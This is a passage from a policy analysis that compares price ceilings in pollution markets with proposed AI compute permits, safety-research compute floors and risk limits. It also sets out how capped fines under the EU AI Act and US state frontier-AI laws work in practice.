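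Each unit covers a ton of emissions, so the reserve added 7 million tons to what companies could emit in 2022 or, if they saved the units, later. The government then had to tighten its settings after losing a court case. The new settings, for 2024 to 2028, put the 2024 trigger, the price at which the state would offer relief, at no less than NZ$184, according to ICAP, an international partnership of governments with carbon markets. That was more than two and a half times the NZ$70 trigger of two years earlier, so a company that had planned its investments around the old trigger would have badly underestimated its maximum cost.

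### Ceilings above the market price

California has a hard price ceiling, at which companies can buy as many extra permits as they need. The state must use the money to replace each excess ton with a reduction elsewhere. This is the closest existing model for a replacement rule, but it remains untested because prices have stayed low. In February 2026 some permits sold at the state's minimum price of $27.94 and others went unsold (E&E News, *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*). In May permits sold for $28.81, only $0.87 above the minimum (von Kaenel, *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote*, 2026). By November the price had reached about $32.88 (KALW, *California's 'cap-and-invest' revenues may not help state meet transit, housing needs*, 2026).

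A utility made the same point about earlier years in a comment that CARB, the state's air regulator, printed in its *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*. The utility wrote that the price had historically been closer to the floor than to the ceiling or either of the reserve levels below it. ICAP notes that California's legislature still kept the cost limits when it extended the program to 2045. A ceiling that nobody uses adds no emissions, and it may still reassure companies about the worst case. But California's experience can't show whether a state could find enough replacement tons in a year when every polluter wanted to pay the ceiling price.

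Australia has avoided that problem by acquiring the replacements first. Its Safeguard Mechanism sets an emissions baseline for each of the country's largest industrial sites. A site that exceeds its baseline must surrender carbon credits, each representing a ton of emissions that someone else has cut or stored. The government gets credits through its own purchase contracts and will sell them to these sites at a fixed price. The price began at A$75 in 2023–24 and rises each year by inflation plus 2%, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Cost containment measure*. For 2026–27 it is A$87.72.

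Companies have made little use of the offer. In the second quarter of 2026, the contracts delivered 0.4 million credits and the government's stock grew by the same amount, to 6.0 million, so sites bought few or none. Another 61.2 million credits were available outside that stock, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Australian environmental markets* (2026). EcoNews' *Latest Safeguard Mechanism data* reports that sites used 10.8 million credits in 2024–25, so the government's stock could cover only about half of a year's use at the fixed price.

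Australia also shows that an unused ceiling doesn't mean companies are making large emissions cuts at their own sites. Emissions at the sites fell by only 2.3% in 2024–25, and EcoNews argues that companies rely on low-quality credits instead of changing their operations. The Carbon Market Institute's *Safeguard Mechanism performance promising as industry prepares for critical review* (2026) calls the program on track, but notes that total emissions exceeded total baselines for the first time since the government reformed the program. If the criticism of the credits is right, the program lost emissions cuts through ordinary trading at prices below the ceiling. The investor group IGCC (2026) wants the government to replace the price cap with a price corridor to encourage more and earlier cuts at the sites.

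### Renewable-energy standards

A renewable-energy standard requires electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Berkeley Lab's *State Electricity Resource Standards* (2026) counts 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, with binding standards, and 16 of them have final targets of at least half of retail sales. Suppliers usually comply by buying certificates from wind and solar farms, one for each megawatt-hour. Many states also let suppliers pay a fixed fee, called an alternative compliance payment, for each certificate they lack, with no limit on the number. In some states and years, suppliers have routinely paid this fee.

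Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fee is $50 for each missing certificate and a supplier needs 200,000 certificates. If new wind farms can supply them for $35 each, the supplier buys them and the fee matters only in a bad year. If planning delays leave every supplier 30% short, the price of a certificate rises to about $50, and this supplier pays $3 million in fees for the 60,000 it can't buy. If a new wind farm needs $60 a certificate to break even, no supplier will pay that, so no one builds the farm. If the state then doubles the target, it collects more fees but gets no new wind farms. Once the next unit costs more than the fee, a stricter rule raises revenue without changing the result, unless the state spends the fees on building what the suppliers did not.

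### When paying becomes the normal way to comply

The level of the ceiling matters most, but a regulator can't judge whether it is high enough just by comparing it with the usual price. Los Angeles's $15,000 ceiling was about eight times the 1999 price of $1,827, yet within two years credits cost nearly four times the ceiling. If a regulator wants companies to use the ceiling only rarely, it has to estimate what compliance would cost if every participant ran short at the same time. It also has to keep that estimate up to date, which New Zealand did not do.

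If an unlimited fee, like those in renewable standards, is set too low, every participant can go on paying it for years. A reserve prevents that, but only while the government keeps to the limit. After their reserves ran out, the RGGI states found more permits and planned a larger reserve. New Zealand instead raised its trigger price sharply, partly because a court forced it to. Companies that had counted on the original terms were wrong in both cases, although the RGGI states' changes helped them.

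When polluters pay to exceed their limits, the use of the money determines whether the missed pollution cuts are delayed or lost. Los Angeles deducted power plants' excess emissions from their future credits, and Australia sells reductions it already owns. A government that spends the money on other things can come to depend on it. In California, a policy expert told KALW that permit prices might need to exceed $40 to make up for revenue that public transit and housing programs could lose. An AI regulator that funded its staff from exemption fees would have a similar reason to want developers to keep paying.

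### What carries over to AI testing

Buyers and regulators should behave much as they did in pollution markets. If early AI testing rules are as loose as RECLAIM's first allocations, developers will have little reason to build testing teams, and if the rules later tighten, they will all be short of testers at once. Regulators would also struggle to keep a price ceiling up to date. Australia's fixed price rose by 17% in three years, but the cost of testing a frontier model could change much faster, since a new kind of model may need far more compute to examine.

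Auctioned reserves would probably work poorly for AI because there are so few developers. RGGI's June 2026 auction had 55 bidders. Its market monitor put the concentration of bids at 523 on a standard index that runs to 10,000, and found no evidence of collusion. Twelve equal bidders, the number of companies METR counted with published safety policies, would score 833, and three would score 3,333. In Los Angeles, power plants with urgent needs and plenty of money quickly exhausted the market's supply. A single AI company with a hard-to-test model could likewise use up a stock of exemptions, so a regulator would do better to give each developer a fixed number that it cannot trade.

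The results for pollution are a much poorer guide to AI safety rules, because safety tests are harder to count than tons of pollution. Even for pollution, EPA advised that a switch to trading requires more inspections and audits at first. When Los Angeles exceeded its limit by 5%, the region got somewhat more smog. If AI developers skipped 5% of their required tests, the result could be no harm at all, or severe harm if the skipped tests were all for biological weapons risks in the same model.

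Letting companies offset pollution from one source by cutting it at another has caused disputes. In 1997, community groups challenged a Los Angeles rule that let companies earn credits by scrapping old cars. Critics of such credits argued that they allowed industrial plants, often in poor neighborhoods, to pollute more in return for cleaner air elsewhere. Most of the companies that had used the credits settled, paying large penalties and funding environmental projects. The mismatch is greater with AI, because testing one company's model does not remove a flaw in another's.

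Australia's approach of collecting replacements in advance would only partly work for AI testing, because a regulator can't stockpile tests of a model that doesn't exist yet. But it can train testers, write test questions and reserve computing time, then sell that capacity at a fixed price when a developer runs short. This would limit the cost without dropping the test, as long as the regulator had enough testers for a year when several developers needed them at once.

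Timing is the hardest difference to overcome. RGGI plants match their allowances to their emissions over three years, and a Los Angeles power plant could use future credits to cover its excess emissions, because a ton cut later offsets most of the harm of a ton emitted now. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers could also finish some tests after release and withdraw the model if it failed them, though this would not undo any harm done in the meantime. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it could still run the tests but could not withdraw the model.

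## How could limits on AI compute and risk include a limit on cost?

Compute is much easier to count than safety tests. Cloud companies already meter and bill it by the chip-hour, so a regulator that sold exemptions from a compute limit would know how much it was selling. Proposals for compute permits mostly let the market set the price, though. Other proposals set aside shares of compute for certain uses or limit the risk of catastrophe directly, and they hold down the cost through customer revenue, thresholds and deadlines.

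### Permits for training runs

A compute permit is a tradable right to use a given amount of compute for a regulated purpose. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for these runs in each period, auction permits and let developers trade them. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards would help determine its risk multiplier, the number of permits it needs for each unit of compute.

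Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run takes 1,000 units of compute, and the multiplier is 2 for a developer with weak safeguards and 1 for a developer with strong ones. At $50,000 a permit, the first developer would pay $100 million and the second $50 million, so strong safeguards save $50 million. If competition for permits drives the price to $200,000, they save $200 million.

Christoph does not propose a ceiling price. A ceiling of $80,000 would cut the weak developer's bill from $400 million to $160 million, but it would also cut the reward for better safeguards from $200 million to $80 million. The ceiling therefore reduces safety more here than it would in a plain permit market, because total compute goes over the cap and developers also have less reason to improve their safeguards.

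A regulator could avoid the second problem by selling permits at the ceiling price only to developers with good evaluations and forbidding resale. If the market price stayed at $200,000, the strong developer would pay $80 million for its run and the weak one would pay $400 million.

The multiplier is hard to predict because a developer planning a run may not know how evaluators will judge its safeguards. A developer that expects a multiplier of 1 and gets 5 owes $400 million even at the ceiling price. To limit the total bill, the regulator would also need to set a maximum multiplier, but developers that reached it would face no further penalty for being more dangerous.

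Penalties can create an unintended ceiling on the permit price. Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. If audits catch one missing permit in ten and the fine is $1 million, cheating costs an average of $100,000 a permit. A developer that considers only average cost will not pay more than that for a real permit. Unlike an official ceiling, this one rewards developers for hiding what they do, which is a good reason to make the penalties rise steeply.

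### Free permits for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a trading scheme for inference to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi do not present it as a safety measure, but it limits cost in a useful way by having the government give the permits away. They chose free permits so that companies would not move abroad to escape the expense.

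A company receives

A = O × B × C

where A is its allowance of power, O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for the power each computation should need, and C is an assistance factor that the regulator can raise or lower for each company. If C is 1 and the company exactly meets the benchmark, its free allowance covers everything it does. A less efficient company must buy permits, and a more efficient one can sell or save its surplus. Companies that exceed their permits face harsh penalties.

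Their model of a company's choice shows what free permits do. The company wants to use more computing because performance improves, but each unit costs a to run and requires a permit worth b. It does best by using

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

units, where k describes how quickly extra computing reduces errors. Take k = 1 and a = 0.01. With no scheme, the company uses 10 units. With a permit price of 0.01 it uses about 7.1, and with a price of 0.03 it uses 5. If the market price would otherwise reach 0.03, a ceiling of 0.01 therefore raises computing from 5 units to 7.1.

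The number of free permits does not appear in this formula. A company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, so it cuts back just as much as if it had bought the permit. At a permit price of 0.01, free permits for about 8.3 units leave the company as well off as it was before the scheme, even though it now uses only 7.1. Free permits can therefore protect a company's finances without loosening the limit, while a price ceiling cannot.

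That result covers a single year. If using more compute this year earns a company more free permits next year, it has a reason to use more, and the total allowance grows with the industry. A safety regime would do better to give each developer a fixed number of permits. The scheme would also need a different target, because it limits only inference and so could push developers to use more of their chips to build new models.

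### Permits to build chips and robots

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A would cap how many robots and how much compute participating countries produce. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), governments would sell permits to the highest bidder, let companies trade them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox say the cap would limit growth to one doubling a year.

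Growiec and colleagues compare the permits to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. They expect the permits to be harder to evade than a tax, because a company must buy them before it builds anything. The dividend offsets some of the cost for citizens, but developers still pay whatever price the auction sets.

A price ceiling would be riskier for AI compute than in a market for yearly use, because chips last for years. Suppose the participating countries have 100 units of compute and allow 100 more this year. If companies buy permits for another 50 at a ceiling price, the total reaches 250 instead of 200. If the countries then let the total double the next year, it reaches 500 instead of 400. They could subtract the extra 50 from next year's permits, as Los Angeles did with its power plants, and bring the total back to 400. But in the meantime, developers could have used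 the extra chips to train models that would remain after the total returned to 400.

Countries would also have to agree on who sells the extra permits. A government that sold them to its own companies and kept the money would gain both revenue and compute by going over the cap. Controlling the sales jointly, or sending the payments to the other members, would reduce that temptation.

### When does expensive compute make AI safer?

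All three schemes can make compute more expensive, and a ceiling limits the increase. How much this reduces safety depends on what developers cut when compute becomes expensive, since they may train less capable models or do less safety research.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a race, while better safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Leaving out constants, the model has

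P = Xp^β

S = Xs^α / P^θ

where

- P is performance, and Xp is the compute that goes into it;
- S is safety, measured as the odds that the developer causes no disaster, and Xs is the compute that goes into it;
- β and α measure how well performance and safety respond to more compute;
- θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

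Suppose a price rise makes every developer halve both kinds of spending. Safety then changes by a factor of 2^(θβ − α). With α and β both at 0.5, safety improves if θ is above 1 and declines if θ is below 1. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19%, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%, because the loss of safety research matters more. Developers in the model can also change how they divide their compute, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict the size of the effect.

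If θ is above α/β, a price ceiling reduces safety whenever the market price would otherwise exceed it. If θ is below α/β, the ceiling improves safety, as would cheaper compute in general. Nobody seems to have a reliable value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies of how performance improves with compute but find much less research on safety. Their model keeps every developer in the race, so it does not cover developers that quit or refuse to join a permit scheme because compute costs too much.

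Lowering costs for one developer has different effects from capping them for all. In the model, cheap compute for a developer that is behind usually brings it closer to the leader, which gives both more reason to skimp on safety. A subsidy that puts one developer far ahead of its rivals can make disaster very unlikely, but a modest one may do harm. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do much better. This supports restricting ceiling-price permits to developers with good evaluations.

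### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI development. The group recommends starting with the simplest and moving toward the more demanding ones, but choosing between the minimum shares and the restriction to older models. Each option limits developers' losses in a different way.

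| Option | Example of the rule | What holds down the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute must serve outside customers | Developers keep selling their existing models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Customer revenue continues, and the safety share starts low |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | The rule costs little if AI is not speeding up research much |
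| Risk limit | A company may create less than a 1% existential risk per month | Safe progress can continue, and the government can relax the limit if China accelerates |

Floors of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that an unregulated developer uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. The floors would increase the compute available to that developer's customers by more than half. If the value of its services grows with the square root of compute, as Gan also assumes, they would immediately be worth about 25% more, but there would be a loss later because better models would arrive late.

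The developer also knows from the start what share of its compute it will owe, whereas a rule that requires testing until a model is safe sets no limit on the testing. But the dollar cost of a floor is open-ended, because it depends on what the chips could have earned elsewhere. A developer with 100,000 chips would owe 219 million chip-hours of safety research a year, worth $438 million at $2 an hour but $2.19 billion if competition for customers raises the value of a chip-hour to $10.

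A price ceiling on the safety floor would let developers pay instead of doing the safety research. At $4 an hour, this developer could skip all of it for $876 million. If it put the freed chips into capability research, that research would rise from 5% to 30% of its compute. Letting developers pay to skip a modest amount of safety work could therefore undo most of the slowdown.

The AI Futures Project proposes a better alternative, letting developers donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. A developer without enough good safety projects of its own can still comply, and the chips aren't used for capability research. If the nonprofits received cash instead, they would have to bid against other developers for the same chips.

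Publishing the safety research is another burden on developers. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project wants developers to publish the results and most of the code from this compute. A developer that used it for capability research would be paying for work that helps its rivals. The rule may discourage developers from using their best code in safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The proposal allows exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to approve others.

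This is one reason to start at about 5%. At that level, society could tolerate the developer misusing the whole share for capability research while auditors worked out the publication rules. The government would raise the floor to around 25% only if the arrangement produced useful safety work without too much capability progress. Starting low limits what developers and the public lose if the rules are badly designed, but it doesn't assure developers that the floor will stop at any particular level.

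In July 2023, OpenAI made a voluntary promise of this kind, pledging 20% of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge didn't cover future purchases, it would take up a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI bought more chips. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, 20% of its present supply is 1.25% of its supply two years later. Even so, OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised compute. If auditors had been checking how the company used its chips, outsiders could have seen any shortfall as it happened.

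### Rules that apply only when danger rises

A 2026 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would redirect compute only if AI research done by AI systems themselves became dangerous enough. The government would first identify which activities could cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications, or making further AI research safer.

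The Institute for Progress wants near-term policies to impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. A conditional rule fits this aim. If there is a 10% chance of crossing a threshold and reallocation would then cost a developer $1 billion, the expected cost is $100 million. An unconditional rule with the same effect would cost $1 billion.

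But the developer may still lose $1 billion, probably when its rivals are moving fastest. Revenue from the redirected compute would cover part of the loss. The conditional rule lowers the average cost without limiting the worst case, so a nervous developer might also want an end date or a cap on the reallocation, such as half of its research compute.

The restriction to older models has a similar condition built in. Using a nine-month-old model hardly slows a developer down if AI systems contribute little to AI research, but it slows the developer down a great deal if each new model greatly speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project thinks that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept the rule because they wouldn't expect it to slow developers down much.

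### Can a limit on risk have a price ceiling?

Under the AI Futures Project's fourth option, outside experts with employee-level access would estimate each company's existential risk, meaning the chance that its AI causes human extinction or permanently takes power from humanity. The government would combine the experts' estimates and require every company to keep its risk below a maximum. Companies could keep advancing if they had good evidence that doing so was safe, so they would have a reason to develop cheaper safeguards.

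It would be very hard to justify a price for exceeding this limit. Suppose someone valued the permanent loss of human control at just $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output. One additional percentage point of risk would then cause $1 trillion in expected harm, more than any AI developer earns in a year. No developer could afford a ceiling price that matched this harm, and a lower price would let developers pay less than the harm they are expected to cause.

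The AI Futures Project would instead limit how much ground US companies can lose to China. It estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The government could relax the risk limit if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. This is a release clause, which some companies have written into their own policies.

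The clause protects American developers from a foreign rival, but it allows more risk when racing is most intense. A government would also have to decide how far the limit could rise, because without an absolute maximum, a fast enough rival could remove the limit altogether. The starting limit is already high. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, while its own example allows a 1% chance of something much worse every month.

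### Pairing a risk limit with a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. No stage may arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months.

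The risk limit applies to the hazard rate, the chance per month of losing control of AI if this has not already happened. Gan sets the limit at 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model, but the regulator has to choose its rule before anyone knows how productive this research is.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month from operating alone. That is about 57 times the limit, so research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months and miss the deadline.

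The break-even point is 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the productivity Gan assumes. Below that level, no rule can keep both promises. A rule could still fail above that level, because the calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety research for the entire period, leaving none to develop the new models.

In Gan's solution, the developer stops improving its AI models for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path, 12 months late. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the developer has four times as much. Development work that once needed half of its compute now needs only one-eighth, which leaves seven-eighths for safety research.

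This plan meets the risk limit if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At 0.69, the total probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether some other plan could meet both the risk limit and the cost limit.

Customers lose 13% of the value of services over five years. The entire loss falls in the first 30 months, when they receive nothing. The five-year loss looks small because services then return to their full-speed level, with better models and far more compute than at the start. Less demanding versions let customers keep some services during the replay.

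| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it meets the risk limit | Catastrophe risk at the assumed productivity | Five-year service loss | Two-year service loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Does not meet it in the scenario | 75% | None | None |
| One year of learning, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| One year of learning, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
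| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% on safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

A regulator with good evidence that safety research is at least as productive as assumed could therefore offer a rule that cuts the five-year loss from 13% to 4.1%. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger would greatly benefit developers as well as the public.

If productivity is lower than expected, one of the promises must be broken. In Gan's simulations, a simpler rule that slows development to stay below the risk limit causes 25 months of delay at half the assumed productivity, and 52 months at one-quarter. A 12-month deadline protects the developer from such delays only if the law lets the deadline override the risk limit; otherwise it is only a target. A deadline with that power would work like a price ceiling measured in time. After 12 months of delay, the developer could proceed and the public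 would bear the remaining risk.

Compute floors avoid the conflict by fixing the delay in advance and letting the risk vary. Gan simulates a version with 25% of compute for safety research and 7.7% for capability research, which always finishes at 30 months. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the effect of the risk limit ranges from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. But if safety research achieves nothing, floors raise the probability by 5.4 points, because the developer spends longer running each dangerous model.

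### How far Gan's numbers can be trusted

Gan describes the inputs as judgments, not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. The productivity figure comes from the same example, in which a good risk limit might reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause produces this reduction and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5–10%. A lower starting risk would not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan scales the risk limit down with it, but it would make the plan's absolute benefit much smaller.

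The plan also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost as models become more capable, the minimum productivity the learn-first plan needs more than doubles, to above the value Gan assumes. That would be a serious problem if the methods that control today's models stop working on very different ones.

A monthly limit can still allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at the maximum for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The 8% result depends on the hazard staying far below the limit for most of the period. A limit on total risk over the period would give the public a clearer guarantee, but it would conflict with the deadline in the same way.

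The 13% figure is a poor guide to developers' compliance costs because it measures what customers lose and leaves out the developer's revenue, wages and debts. Under the strictest plan, a company would have no customers for two and a half years, yet its compute would grow 32-fold because the model assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the rule. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips without a large subsidy. The AI Futures Project's 70% floor for customers avoids this problem but leaves much less compute for safety research.

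Gan also doesn't model the rival directly, but represents it by a fixed 12-month limit on delay, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. If the safe delay were only six months, the total time would shrink to 24 months, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72 of the assumed value. A rival that sped up in response to the pause could shorten the available time after the regulator had committed to its rule.

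## What ways out do AI laws and company safety policies already contain?

The limits on delay and risk described above are still proposals, but AI laws and company policies already limit what a developer can lose, though mostly without calling it cost control. The laws cap fines and give smaller developers lighter duties. Several company policies let the developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without any.

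### The maximum fines

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, a fine can exceed 3% of turnover, and it could reach 15% for a provider with a turnover of €100 million.

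American states set much lower limits. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the penalty to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The act originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois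 Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The table compares these fines with the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
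| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% |

This developer earns $1 million every 26 minutes. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained on $1 billion of compute, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

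The state maximums do not set a clear limit on total penalties, because they apply to each violation. The full text of SB 53, as reproduced unofficially in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer ignored its framework for 100 days and a court counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum would be $100 million.

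### When does a fine work as a price?

The legal scholar Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), defined a price as what someone pays to do something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. A firm that pays the ceiling price in a pollution market has complied, but a developer that pays a fine under any of these AI laws still has to do what it failed to do.

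People also respond differently to prices and sanctions. If a price rises slightly, they buy slightly less. A sanction makes costs jump as soon as someone crosses a legal line, so most people stay on the right side of it even if the lawmaker set the amount only roughly. But a company that looks only at money will treat a small, capped sanction as a price and pay it whenever crossing the line saves more.

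Suppose a developer's framework requires it to stop training for two weeks while it builds new safeguards. With 100,000 idle chips, as in the earlier estimate, the halt costs $33.6 million at $1 per chip-hour. Suppose also that if the developer carries on, there is a 25% chance that the authorities discover the breach and impose the maximum fine. (The chance is invented.)

If a violation of SB 53 has a 25% chance of being discovered, the expected fine for a single violation is $250,000. Even if discovery were certain, the developer would save $32.6 million by breaking its promise to halt. At a 25% chance, a court would have to count at least 135 separate violations before the expected fine exceeded the cost of the halt.

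If the EU rules required the same halt, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would face an expected fine of $150 million for continuing, so stopping would be much cheaper. The maximum fine would deter the developer if the chance of discovery was above 5.6%. But fines must be proportionate, and the Commission's power to impose them is too new for anyone to know what a typical fine will be. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 56% to deter the developer.

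Other parts of the laws make it harder for a developer to break the rules and simply pay the fine. Before a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it has to publish a summary of the steps it took under its framework. If it skipped a required halt, it must either reveal the breach or risk another violation by misleading the public. Even if it doesn't release the model, it has to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report violations to the Attorney General, which makes violations more likely to be discovered.

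Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request faces a further fine, with the same maximum as the first, so paying for the original breach doesn't end its liability. The provider can end the case by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding. This way out therefore requires the provider to improve its safeguards.

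When the EU sets the fine, it also considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A provider that had planned to break the rules and pay would therefore have a weak case for leniency, which makes the fine different from a true price, since a price would not depend on the buyer's intentions.

The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, which preceded the signed Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this requirement begins in 2027. It could stop a developer that refuses to file, but a developer with dangerous models would still meet it by filing the statement and paying the fee.

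### Lighter duties and shared evidence

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois uses the same threshold, as does New York (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

California's SB 53 doesn't require smaller frontier developers to have a safety framework. When they release a model, they must publish a short report with details such as its supported languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

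These thresholds protect the companies that can least afford to comply, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023 (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*). A company with $1 billion from investors and few customers could pay for several such runs and still count as small. Falling compute prices will let more companies do so. A company whose revenue passes $500 million takes on all the heavier duties at once, which in Illinois will include a yearly outside audit from 2028.

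The laws also avoid some duplicate work. A developer in California can use the technical document it publishes with a model as its required transparency report. The state can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois's engrossed bill let compliance with federal rules replace more of the state's requirements, but only if those rules included comparable outside audits.

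Another exemption in SB 53 could matter more. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. If the federal government wanted a model quickly, it could use a contract to release the developer from some of its duties under the law. Unlike a price ceiling, this exemption has no price, and only developers with federal contracts can use it.

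The EU's Code of Practice reduces repeated testing of similar models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has a developer fully reassess its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip this for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified, and doesn't have to give independent evaluators access to that model.

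Reusing evidence makes sense if a developer has made a slightly smaller version of a model with the same training methods. But the evidence a developer uses to show that two models are similar may not reveal a new flaw, and outside evaluators can't correct the mistake if they don't see the model. A regulator could keep most of the savings by having evaluators check a random sample of similarity claims.

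### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They expect future AI systems to run safety evaluations, write transparency reports and monitor for incidents, among other tasks.

O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a law against exporting, without authorization, models that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Checking for this ability now relies heavily on human experts, which smaller companies may struggle to afford. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated system that could do the check for no more than $10,000 per model, wrongly flagging at most 1% of the models outside the law and missing at most 1% of those it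 covered. They offer all these figures as illustrations.

The $10,000 limit determines when the rule takes effect, unlike a price ceiling, which applies while a rule is in force. Developers don't have to comply until the cost of the check falls below $10,000, and then they all do. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that this caps the cost for every regulated firm, whereas size thresholds only direct the cost toward firms that can afford it.

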